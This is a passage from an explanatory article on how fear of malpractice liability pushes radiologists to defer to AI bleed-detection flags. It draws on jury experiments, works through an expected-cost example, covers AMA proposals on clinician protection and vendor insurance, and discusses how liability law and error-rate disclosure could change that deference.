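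These experiments tested only cases where a radiologist wrongly rejected the AI's flag or missed a bleed that the AI also missed. They did not test cases where a radiologist followed a false flag and ordered an unnecessary scan. That mistake usually does less harm, and the patient or insurer pays most of the cost. A doctor worried about a lawsuit therefore has much more to fear from ignoring a true warning than from following a false one.

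Suppose a radiologist looks carefully at a scan flagged for a bleed, finds nothing and judges that the flag has a 2 percent chance of being right. If a miss is 20 times as bad for patients as a needless follow-up, the follow-up is worthwhile only above about 4.8 percent, so the radiologist should override the flag. But ordering another scan takes the radiologist 5 minutes, while a missed bleed would lead to an average of 100 hours of legal trouble. At a 2 percent chance, the radiologist's expected loss from not ordering the scan is two hours, so ordering it is in their own interest unless the chance of a bleed is below about 0.08 percent, or 1 in 1,200.

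A radiologist can rarely justify that much confidence from a scan, so they will order a follow-up after almost every flag, whatever the scan shows. Grayson Baird, who co-wrote the double-reading study, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI because "if you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you". The extra tests cause patients anxiety and discomfort, and everyone pays for them.

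Doctors practiced defensively long before AI. An AI flag adds to the pressure to do so by leaving a record that the system detected the problem. It also makes that pressure arise more often, because without the flag the radiologist would have had no warning to reject.

Fear of blame encourages people to act on an AI's warnings (compliance) more than to assume all is well when it gives none (reliance). A radiologist who suspects a bleed that the AI has missed has little legal reason to drop the suspicion, because half of the jurors still sided against a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI also missed.

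For radiologists who give too little weight to an accurate AI, fear of a lawsuit could even improve their diagnoses on average. None of these experiments observed radiologists' behavior, so it is uncertain how strongly radiologists respond to the risk of blame.

In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for federal and state laws to protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. According to Bettelheim, it also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry enough liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance. Bettelheim quotes Johns Hopkins researchers who argue that responsibility "unduly shifts to the human operator" because people see the operator as in control. They note that people consistently hold physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

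Whether protecting doctors from lawsuits would reduce deference to AI depends on what the protection covers. If it covered doctors who followed bad advice but not those who overrode good advice, following the AI would become even safer legally, and the pressure to defer would increase. A law that judged both choices by whether they were reasonable on the evidence available at the time would not favor either. Doctors who could never be sued might check the AI's advice less often, because in the effort-cost model, people with less at stake in a correct answer have less reason to work the case out themselves.

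Disclosing error rates has fewer drawbacks. Doctors could use the rates to decide whether to override the system, and jurors could use them to judge whether an override was reasonable. The rates would have to come from patients like the one in the case, because a system's error rate on an unusual scan can be very different from its average.
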